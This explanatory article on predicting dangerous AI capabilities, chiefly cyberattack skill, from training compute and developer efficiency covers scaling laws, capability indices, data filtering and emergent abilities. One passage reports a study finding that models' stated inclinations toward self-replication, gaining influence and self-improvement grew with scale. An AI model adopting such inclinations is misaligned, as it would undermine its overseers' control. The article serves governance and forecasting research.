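# Predicting specific dangerous AI capabilities from training compute when efficiency is known

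## Training compute, pretraining loss and capability thresholds

A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 starts as a program that predicts text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, to improve its predictions, and further training turns it into an assistant or an agent. The amount of arithmetic this takes is called training compute and is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Since about 2020 researchers have known that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error in a regular way. Compute is also one of the few facts about a model that outsiders can hope to learn, so proposals for governing AI often use it as a stand-in for what the model can do. It is much less clear that anyone can infer from compute whether a model has a particular dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems,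 even if they know how efficiently the developer uses that compute.

Suppose a rival company or state declares that it trained a new model with 10^27 FLOP. That is close to the largest recent runs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates about half as much for xAI's Grok 4. An outsider, perhaps a regulator or another government, cannot test the model but knows the rival's efficiency, which is how much of a stated result the rival gets from each unit of training compute. What it means to know an efficiency depends on the result, which here is prediction error. If the rival needs only a third of the compute that a fixed reference method would need to reach the same prediction error, its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by efficiency relative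 to that reference, is 3×10^27 FLOP.

The outsider must decide whether this model could have crossed a capability threshold for cyberattacks, meaning a stated level of skill at which some rule or safeguard should take effect. As an example of this skill, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. In this case, the threshold is success on half of a fixed set of similar tasks without human help.

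### What pretraining loss measures

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever worked. According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools) lets it apply that knowledge.

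Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen, measured before any post-training. A lower loss means better predictions. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth and zero for a probability of one. The loss is the average of these errors over every token in a test set.

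The leading companies kept their pretraining losses private for years, until OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures in November 2026 and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary of the post in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This small difference separated two generations of model. Raising *e* to the power of the loss shows that GPT-3.5's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely next tokens, and GPT-4's as uncertain as a choice among 2.5.

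The figures hold only for one test set, which OpenAI drew from its own code. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores also depend on the training data and the tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into tokens), so a 0.91 at one company may not equal a 0.91 at another. OpenAI also plotted its losses against dates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that these losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Raschka regretted the lack of a similar plot against training FLOP, which is the one an outsider would want.

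### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other measure, to compute, model size or data. The standard form for compute is

L(C) = E + A·C^(-a)

Here C is training compute and L(C) is the loss that a run of that size reaches. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large C grows. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) gives the usual interpretation of E as the entropy of natural text, since even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will pick next. The remaining term, A·C^(-a), is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows. A sets its size and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks. Researchers commonly fit the curve to the lowest loss anyone reached at each level of compute, as *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) does, so it describes good runs, and a careless developer's run will have a higher loss.

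Some invented numbers show how the law behaves. Let E be 1.5, A be 200 and a be 0.1.

| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1.002 | 2.502 | |
| 10^24 | 0.796 | 2.296 | 0.206 |
| 10^25 | 0.632 | 2.132 | 0.164 |
| 10^26 | 0.502 | 2.002 | 0.130 |
| 10^27 | 0.399 | 1.899 | 0.103 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion, about a fifth. The total loss falls by a little less each time, and ten thousand times more compute lowers it only from 2.5 to 1.9. People call loss predictable because the logarithm of the reducible loss, plotted against the logarithm of compute, forms a straight line with slope -a, which is easy to extend.

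The exponent is small because extra compute has to be divided between parameters and training tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens; *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. At that rate, 10^27 FLOP would train a model of a trillion parameters on about 167 trillion tokens. Too few parameters or too little data keeps the loss high, so a sensible developer increases both together, and ten times the compute then allows only about 3.2 times as much of each. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) give the general result in *Small-Scale Experiments*: if loss falls with parameters at exponent ι and with data at exponent κ, the best attainable loss falls with compute at exponent ικ/(ι+κ). If both are 0.2, the compute exponent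 is 0.1, as in the example.

With the table's law as the reference method, the rival's effective compute of 3×10^27 gives a predicted loss of 1.858. Small errors in the compute figure barely change this prediction. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log and disclose how they use their compute, and argues that robust auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies try to cheat. An error of that size in the declared run would change the predicted loss by 0.002.

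The same flatness makes it harder to estimate compute from loss. At this point on the curve, lowering the loss by 0.01 takes about a third more compute. So if a skill appears at a specific loss, and the outsider's estimate of that loss is off by 0.01, its estimate of the compute at which the skill appears is off by about a third.

### From compute to a threshold

A predicted loss of 1.858 does not directly measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The outsider has to infer loss from the declared run's compute, general capability from loss, the specific skill from general capability, and whether that skill reaches the threshold. Each inference can add uncertainty.

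The link from compute to loss is the most predictable of these links, though it has weaknesses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model, because its slope can differ between experimental regimes. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted formula also depends on the range of compute and the set of training runs used to fit it. The paper's own fits cover 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, at least ten million times less than the rival's run. Lourie and colleagues found that the quality of the small experiments matters a great deal. When they tried only four settings of the training procedure at each model size, they saw no law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, they warn, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. Knowing the rival's efficiency helps most at this link, because it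 shows where the rival's run falls on the curve.

General capability is harder to measure than loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026. The units of such an index come from the statistical model used to build it, so a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale need not represent the same improvement in capability as a ten-point gain at the top.

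Post-training is the main reason why models with similar pretraining loss can differ in general capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz saw little difference on OpenAI's published curve between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The amount of compute spent on post-training also does not determine how much it improves a model. Epoch AI says OpenAI did not simply scale up post-training on its larger GPT-4.5 because doing so requires testing and experiments, and because good data takes time to design and collect.

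The rival's declared 10^27 FLOP is harder to interpret if it covers both pretraining and post-training. If a third of that compute went to post-training, the predicted pretraining loss would be only about 0.015 higher, but the model's capabilities might change far more.

A capability index is a kind of average, so it only loosely constrains any single skill. Two models with equal scores can differ in cyberattack skill because one developer trained more on code, or on security problems in particular. A skill may also be emergent, meaning that it appears at larger scale but is absent, or at chance level, in smaller models. Observing the smaller models gives little warning of such a skill.

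The last link, comparing a model's skill with a threshold, requires someone to turn a worry about real attacks into a test with a pass mark. The result depends on how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, and how much money it may spend on each target. With a pass mark of 50 percent, models that succeed on 45 and 55 percent of the tasks fall on opposite sides despite having nearly the same skill. To predict which side a model near the pass mark will fall on, an outsider needs a more precise estimate of its skill than "quite good at hacking."

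Forecasters sometimes skip the intermediate steps between training compute and task performance. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares one-step methods, which predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, with two-step methods, which first predict a general capability measure. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, object to two-step methods because the errors of each stage compound. Removing a stage eliminates the error from fitting it, but models of the same size will still differ at a task because of their data and post-training, and those differences will appear as scatter around the single fitted curve.

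### Best guesses and bounds

Suppose the outsider concludes from this that the rival's model probably succeeds on about 20 percent of the cyberattack tasks. That figure is its central estimate if it thinks the true rate is equally likely to be higher or lower. A safe upper bound is a rate that the true one has at most a small, stated probability of exceeding. If that probability is 5 percent, the bound might be 60 percent. The central estimate is then well below the 50 percent threshold, but the upper bound is above it.

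It often helps to put the same uncertainty in terms of compute. The crossing point of a skill is the amount of effective compute at which the skill first reaches its threshold. The outsider already knows the rival's effective compute, 3×10^27 FLOP, so what remains is whether the crossing point lies above or below that figure. High capability corresponds to a low crossing point, which means that a safe upper bound on the skill becomes a cautious *lower* value for the crossing point. Say the central estimate of the crossing point is 10^28 FLOP, and the outsider gives a 5 percent chance that it lies below 2×10^27. The best guess is that the rival has used less than a third of the compute it would need. Yet if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is an 11 percent chance that the model has already crossed. (These figures are made up; how wide the margin should really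 be depends on the evidence about particular skills.)

The number the outsider should use depends on its purpose. An analyst deciding where to send a small research budget can use the central estimate, because errors in either direction do about equal harm. Using that estimate as a limit is riskier. If a treaty allows any run below the central estimate of the crossing point, a rival who trains right up to the limit has an even chance of gaining the skill the treaty was meant to prevent, without breaking any rule. The error may be discovered only when somebody uses the skill.

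Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, apply the same asymmetry to a related question, which uses of compute a limit on AI progress should count. They would much rather count something harmless than miss something that speeds up AI. Counting everything an AI company does would be the simplest definition and very hard to evade, but it would leave the company no spare compute for safety work, so they accept a more complicated rule that exempts some activities. A bound on capability involves a similar tradeoff. The only bound that could never fail is one that treats every model as over the threshold, and it couldn't distinguish a dangerous run from a harmless one. The definition of a safe upper bound therefore includes a stated probability of being wrong. The outsider has to choose how much of that risk to accept, and each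 reduction in it rules out more runs that would have been harmless.

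## What it means to know a rival's efficiency

The rival's threefold efficiency advantage over the reference method applies to prediction error. The advantage might be fivefold for mathematics problems, and twofold or fiftyfold for breaking into computers. Efficiency depends on the measure, and people who say they know a developer's efficiency may mean efficiency measured by loss, by score on a general index, or by score on every task. What an outsider can infer about cyberattacks depends heavily on which of these they mean.

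### Loss, index score or every task

Suppose the outsider knows only the rival's loss efficiency, meaning the pretraining loss the rival reaches with a given amount of compute. The outsider can predict a loss of 1.858 for the declared run, as before. But that loss is an average over tokens that mostly have nothing to do with computer security, and post-training can still change what the model can do.

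Index efficiency, the general index score that the rival reaches per unit of compute, seems to give more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, fitted the following formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (Q_m − D_b))

Q_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Once other models' results have fixed α_b and D_b, the outsider needs only Q_m for the rival's model to predict its score on every benchmark, including the cyberattack test if it is one of them. Epoch AI publishes curves of this kind.

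But the prediction describes a typical model at that level. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71 percent of the variation on average, and some of its errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. The outsider should worry most about a rival with a mediocre ECI and excellent attack skills.

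An outsider who knew the rival's efficiency at every task, including cyberattacks, would already have the answer, because somebody would have had to run the attack tests on the rival's models at about this scale. With those results, the outsider would not need to infer anything from compute. The prediction problem arises only when the outsider knows the loss or the index score but has not been able to test the skill it wants to know about.

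### The case that one number is nearly enough

There is a serious argument that a general score would do. It goes back to Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, who wanted a scaling law that would hold across companies. They proposed that every model has a short list of underlying capabilities, S_m, and that two equations link compute to tasks:

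S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f

σ⁻¹(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

C_m is the training compute of model m, and f is its family, a group of models that share a recipe but differ in size, such as Meta's Llama-2 models. E_m is the model's error rate on some task, and σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the S-shaped curve. For each capability, θ_f is how fast the family improves with extra compute, and ν_f is its starting level. β and α are constants specific to the task.

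The second equation does not contain f, so two models with the same capabilities should do equally well on a task, whoever made them. Everything specific to a developer is in θ_f and ν_f, which together are its efficiency. If this is right, an outsider who knows a rival's compute and efficiency can work out the error rate of the rival's model on any task whose constants are known from other models.

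The evidence is good but limited. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to find the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. The first, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80 percent, and the other two gave more weight to reasoning and programming. Within each family, the first combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

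The law also predicted results on tasks well outside the original eight. Ruan and colleagues set aside the best tenth of models on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks, and fitted the law to the weaker ones. The typical miss on the stronger models, including GPT-4, was about 1.5 percentage points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. When they predicted how well stronger models would multiply two-digit numbers, adjusting for efficiency by using the capability list instead of raw training FLOP cut the typical miss from 35 points to 10.

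Later data from other leaderboards points the same way. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was still 0.68 when the two came from different categories. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 and tried to predict scores on tests of professional and agentic work from the other tests. A simple average of those other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and a three-factor description 81 percent. (The advantage of three factors disappeared with a different kind of statistical model, which fitted worse.)

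The GPT-4 result is of limited help to the outsider, who cannot test the rival's model. Ruan and colleagues worked out GPT-4's capabilities from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, without knowing its training compute. The outsider has to use the first equation instead, where efficiency consists of a rate and a starting level for each capability, or six numbers for three capabilities. An index score roughly determines the first capability but not the other two.

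Those two account for less than a fifth of the variation between models, but a particular skill may depend on them more than on anything else. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, got a weight of 3.36 in the fit for AgentBoard, while MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, got −0.10. Carrying out a cyberattack is more like programming than like answering exam questions.

Even on the first capability, the compute multiple that describes a developer's efficiency changes with scale. Ruan and colleagues' fitted lines imply that a Qwen1.5 model trained with 10^23 FLOP matched a Llama-2 model trained with about 2.6 times as much. At 10^24 FLOP the advantage fell to 1.8 times, because Llama-2 gained more from each tenfold increase in compute. An outsider who learned a rival's efficiency from its small models would have the wrong figure for its large ones.

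The high percentages are partly due to the range of models compared. A model from 2026 beats one from 2022 at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will rank them the same way, and Epoch AI cautions that comparing models released years apart inflates its correlations. The outsider already knows how much compute the rival used and wants to know how much skills vary among models with *similar* compute. Test results agree less closely among those models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, took scores from an older leaderboard and removed the part that a scaling law would predict. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tests then fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Zhu made a similar correction for release date, the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although with only 96 model configurations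 the margin of error on that drop includes zero.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for the correlation between benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for each improvement. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds. The post cites slight evidence for the contingent world. The data contain a second pattern, in which models are strong on agentic tasks but weak on vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all Claudes.

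This may be the most important uncertainty for an outsider. If the correlation between skills is contingent, it reflects what commercial developers choose to work on. A military laboratory has different customers, so there is no reason to expect its models to have the usual balance of skills.

Some disagreement between tests does result from differences in how much practice models have had. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the same models differently until the experimenters briefly trained every model on the task being tested. The rankings then largely agreed. So a general score may be a better guide to what a model could do after practice than to what it does now. This is somewhat useful to an outsider who wants an upper bound, but the rival decides how much practice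 its models get at attacking computers.

### Equal compute, different data

A clean way to test whether efficiency is a single number is to hold compute fixed and change the training data. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) did this with two series of models that shared an architecture and differed only in the proportions in which they mixed the same sources of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking for the most likely continuation of a passage, and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. Ge and colleagues conclude that no single function maps compute to task performance.

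They also tested how well average loss predicts scores across more than 50 open models, some of which had been through post-training. For the larger models they held out, the predictions were typically off by about 24 points on BBH but under 6 on HellaSwag. Giving more weight to the tokens that mattered for reasoning cut the BBH error to about 5 points, because the losses on individual tokens contained information that averaging had removed.

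A skill can also be missing altogether. Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, with up to 6×10^21 FLOP. The models scored well above chance on eight tasks, and their accuracy followed a smooth curve. They stayed at chance on code and mathematics, because C4 contains little of either. Anyone who judged the models by their compute and those eight tasks would have wrongly concluded that they could program.

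It could still be that such differences fade as models grow. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models, 85 on each of three bodies of text, at matched budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. They compared the error on one kind of text with the error on another:

G(F) = γ · F^Δβ

G is the ratio of the two errors, F is compute, γ reflects the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. A negative Δβ means that the weaker subject is catching up, as happened on MMLU. The table gives the percentage by which each group of subjects trailed science and engineering at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP.

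| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile (openly licensed text) | 29 → under 5 | 16 → under 5 | 19 → under 5 |
| DCLM (filtered web pages) | 21 → 12 | 8 → 2 | 4 → 0 |
| Nemotron-CC (web and synthetic text) | 21 → 4 | 9 → 0 | 8 → 0 |

This supports the one-number view, at least for academic knowledge, but varieties of English behaved differently. Relative to American English, the models' handling of Canadian English improved by 0.3 to 0.5 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, while their handling of Sri Lankan English worsened by 0.5 to 0.9 percent and of Nigerian English by 0.3 to 0.8 percent. Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other on CommonPile, but by 10^20 FLOP, Singaporean English was about 2 percent behind American English and Nigerian English about 5 percent behind. Varieties with more English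 speakers online tended to gain ground (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84), which suggests that the amount of relevant text affects how fast a model improves as well as where it starts.

Held and colleagues also measured the probability that models assigned to answers expressing dangerous inclinations. Answers in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely with scale. Answers that expressed scheming or resistance to correction stayed flat or became less likely, by up to 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in scale. These are stated attitudes rather than skills, but they too responded differently to scale. All of these runs used far less compute than the rival's, so we can only guess whether cyberattack skill at 10^27 FLOP would behave like the humanities or like Nigerian English.

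The largest gap between general and particular efficiency comes from an experiment designed to create one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Medicine stood in for dangerous skills because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show those skills. When they removed whole documents, their largest model did as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with about 30 times less compute. When they removed individual medical tokens instead, the factor was more than 7,000. That model scored around chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. The factor also grew with model size.

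Rathi and Radford used filtering to make models safer, and a model filtered this way would lead the outsider to overestimate a skill. But the outsider could easily make the opposite error. Rathi and Radford note that most leading companies already do some basic filtering for safety. If the outsider estimates a crossing point from those companies' models, the estimate will be too high for a rival that filters nothing.

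### Two developers with the same average

Suppose two developers each train a model with 10^27 FLOP. Developer A uses a balanced mix of text and is three times as efficient as the reference method at each of ten skills, including cyberattacks. Developer B trains heavily on code and security material and is 30 times as efficient as the reference at cyberattacks and 2.3 times as efficient at each of the other nine skills. Both have the same average efficiency (using a geometric mean, because efficiency multiplies compute). An outsider who knows only this average would estimate that both have 3×10^27 FLOP of effective compute.

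For cyberattacks, A's effective compute really is 3×10^27, but B's is 3×10^28. If the crossing point is 10^28, as in the earlier example, A is well below it and B has three times the effective compute needed to reach it. If the index averaged 40 skills instead of ten, B's other efficiencies would only need to drop from 3 to 2.8 to hide the difference, and if it included no security test, they wouldn't need to drop at all.

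Knowing the loss doesn't help much either. Suppose 2 percent of the tokens in the test set concern security, and the scaling law from the earlier table applies separately to security text and to everything else. B's tenfold advantage then lowers its loss on security text by 0.074, but its average loss by only 0.0015. Using about 4 percent less effective compute on everything else would cancel out the drop in average loss.

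The numbers are invented, but developers do adjust their mix of data in this way. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training about 60 small models on different mixes to learn how the proportions affect each group of capabilities, then using the results to choose the mix. The loss in other capabilities may also be smaller than B's. *SPT* (2026) varied the share of material on agentic skills within a fixed number of training tokens and found that blending it with general text gave better agentic results than either kind of text alone. *MiST* (2026) reports that further training an open model, Qwen3-8B, for cybersecurity improved its results on security tests and raised its average on four general benchmarks from 82.5 to 85.8, mostly because of a single benchmark. The further training took extra compute, so this isn't a matched comparison, but it shows that a developer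 can specialise a model in security without lowering its general scores in a way that would reveal the specialisation.

None of these experiments measured how far a determined developer could raise its efficiency at cyberattacks above its average, so a factor of ten may be too high or too low. The outsider still needs an estimate, because in this example any factor above about 3.3 puts the rival over the threshold.

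## Abrupt gains: steepness, metric effects and unpredictability

The comparison between developers A and B relied on a crossing point of 10^28 FLOP. Forecasters must estimate that figure from models that have not reached it, which is hardest for emergent skills. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether models gain these skills abruptly or the scoring only makes it look that way.

### The 2022 definition

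Most researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, a definition from Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On a plot against training compute, the score for an emergent ability stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. The idea comes from physics, where Philip Anderson argued in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", that entirely new properties appear as systems become more complex.

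Many of the early examples of abrupt gains came from arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes one in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent for one with 13 billion, and 80 percent for one with 175 billion.

The same ability can appear at different scales in different models. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models began to score above zero at about 2×10^22 FLOP of training compute, while Google's LaMDA models did so at about 10^23. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance although two larger models trained with more compute did not. They suggest better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

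"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" concludes from its definition of emergence that nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating the results of smaller models. This conclusion conflates three properties that an outsider should consider separately.

### Steep, unforecastable or merely unexpected

A curve is steep if a small increase in compute takes the score from near the bottom to near the top. Its location is unpredictable if the results of smaller models leave a wide range of compute levels at which the score could cross a given threshold. A gain is unexpected if nobody predicted it, perhaps only because nobody tried.

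Ice melts abruptly, but at a temperature anyone can look up. Something similar can happen with language models. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, worked on a stock example of emergence called Emoji Movie, in which a model has to name a film from a string of emoji. From models with up to 1.5 billion parameters they predicted that a model with 2.4 billion would succeed 0.31 percent of the time, and it succeeded 0.26 percent of the time. (This is still the foot of the curve, so they had located the start of the climb and not the top.)

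A gentle curve can be harder to forecast than a steep one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five families of models. For about 90 percent of the science questions in ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. When they instead measured the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong options, only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high, because the probabilities of the wrong options also fluctuate as models grow. This relative probability is continuous, so the weaker correlation does not come from a scoring rule that creates jumps.

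Noise makes it harder to predict the compute at which a score will cross a danger threshold when the curve is gentle. Suppose models scatter around the curve by 5 points. If the score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, that scatter makes the crossing point uncertain by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2. If the score rises by 60 points instead, the uncertainty is a factor of only about 1.2. A steep curve gives less warning, but once its position is known, it separates safe runs from dangerous ones more cleanly.

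The gain on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, was unexpected but not necessarily abrupt. GPT-3, trained with about 3×10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested building a different kind of model. That diagnosis was wrong, since PaLM later beat chance with 2.5×10^24 FLOP and no such redesign. However, the next smaller PaLM had roughly a tenth of the compute, and the score could have risen gradually between the two.

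### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from the metric, meaning the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Suppose an answer is k tokens long and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

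exact match = p × p × ... × p = p^k

For an answer of 20 tokens this gives:

| Probability that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Between the first row and the third, the model eliminates four of its six mistakes, but exact match rises only to 0.12. Most of the gain in exact match comes from eliminating the last two mistakes. A metric that counted wrong tokens would show steady progress.

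The scaling law connects this to compute. A token's loss is −log p, so p is *e* to the power of minus the loss. If the loss on the answer's tokens follows A·C^(-a), with no irreducible part, then

exact match = exp(−k·A·C^(-a))

If ten times the compute halves the loss per token, it exactly offsets a doubling of the answer's length. On a logarithmic compute axis, the accuracy curve for 40-token answers then has the same shape as the curve for 20-token answers but lies one order of magnitude further right. Under these assumptions, task length shifts the curve without changing its steepness. The ability to do long tasks seems to appear suddenly partly because most tested models fall on the flat stretch to the left.

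Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation includes a crude approximation and that errors on different tokens are not independent. If a model that gets the first digit right also tends to get the others right, exact match will be higher than the p^k that independence implies. Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation. A model gets credit when it assigns the highest probability to the right option, so a rise in that probability from 0.24 to 0.27 can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

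"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the argument that abrupt gains can come from the choice of metric. Across four GPT-3 models, accuracy on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. The improvement was smooth when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to correct an answer. In BIG-Bench, which uses 39 preferred metrics, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading. The paper also produced a jump deliberately, using a network that compresses and reconstructs images. As the network grew, its average error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

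Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose scores had not risen. They pointed out that this improvement did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that the mirage existed only because of "the programmers' choice of metric". The paper's limitations section makes a narrower claim, that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and explicitly does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

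### What small tests miss

The lowest score above zero on a 50-question test is 2 percent. A model that gets each token of a 20-token answer right with probability 0.80 solves about 1.2 percent of the problems, so it has a 56 percent chance of solving none of the 50. An examiner who saw that score of zero might conclude that the skill was absent, but no successes in 50 attempts is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true rate of almost 6 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model they tested beat chance on exact match.

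Hu and colleagues sampled more answers per question instead of adding questions. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until a fixed number r of them pass, in practice one or two. If that takes K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K. They usually stopped after 100,000 samples, so they could detect success rates of about one in 100,000. They kept exact match, or whichever other test of success mattered, and measured the success rate more finely.

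They expected success rates to follow the exponential formula above, with the number of parameters N in place of compute. Taking logarithms twice turns that curve into a straight line:

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α·log N

The constant c reflects the difficulty and length of the answer, and α is the speed of improvement. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test still provide points on this line, which can be extended to forecast a larger model's performance. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, a refined version of this method correctly forecast the 2.4-billion-parameter model's pass rate of 5.99 percent to two decimal places.

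Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks that require a model to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of them, success rose faster and faster relative to the formula, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts, leaving too few points to judge. An outsider who extended a straight line from the early points of an accelerating curve would place the crossing point too high. That error is dangerous because the capability would appear earlier than predicted. The evidence is weak because each task had only 20 questions and no model had more than 2.4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues also say that they fitted these curves only after the fact and are still far from predicting them.

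### A threshold that survives other metrics

If metrics cause the jumps, a continuous metric should remove them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, checked this by training three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested copies of the models saved about every 43 billion tokens during training. The 12 tests covered factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, pronouns, examinations and mathematical word problems, each in both languages.

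Scores on eight of the tests improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese examination set C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), all three models scored no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

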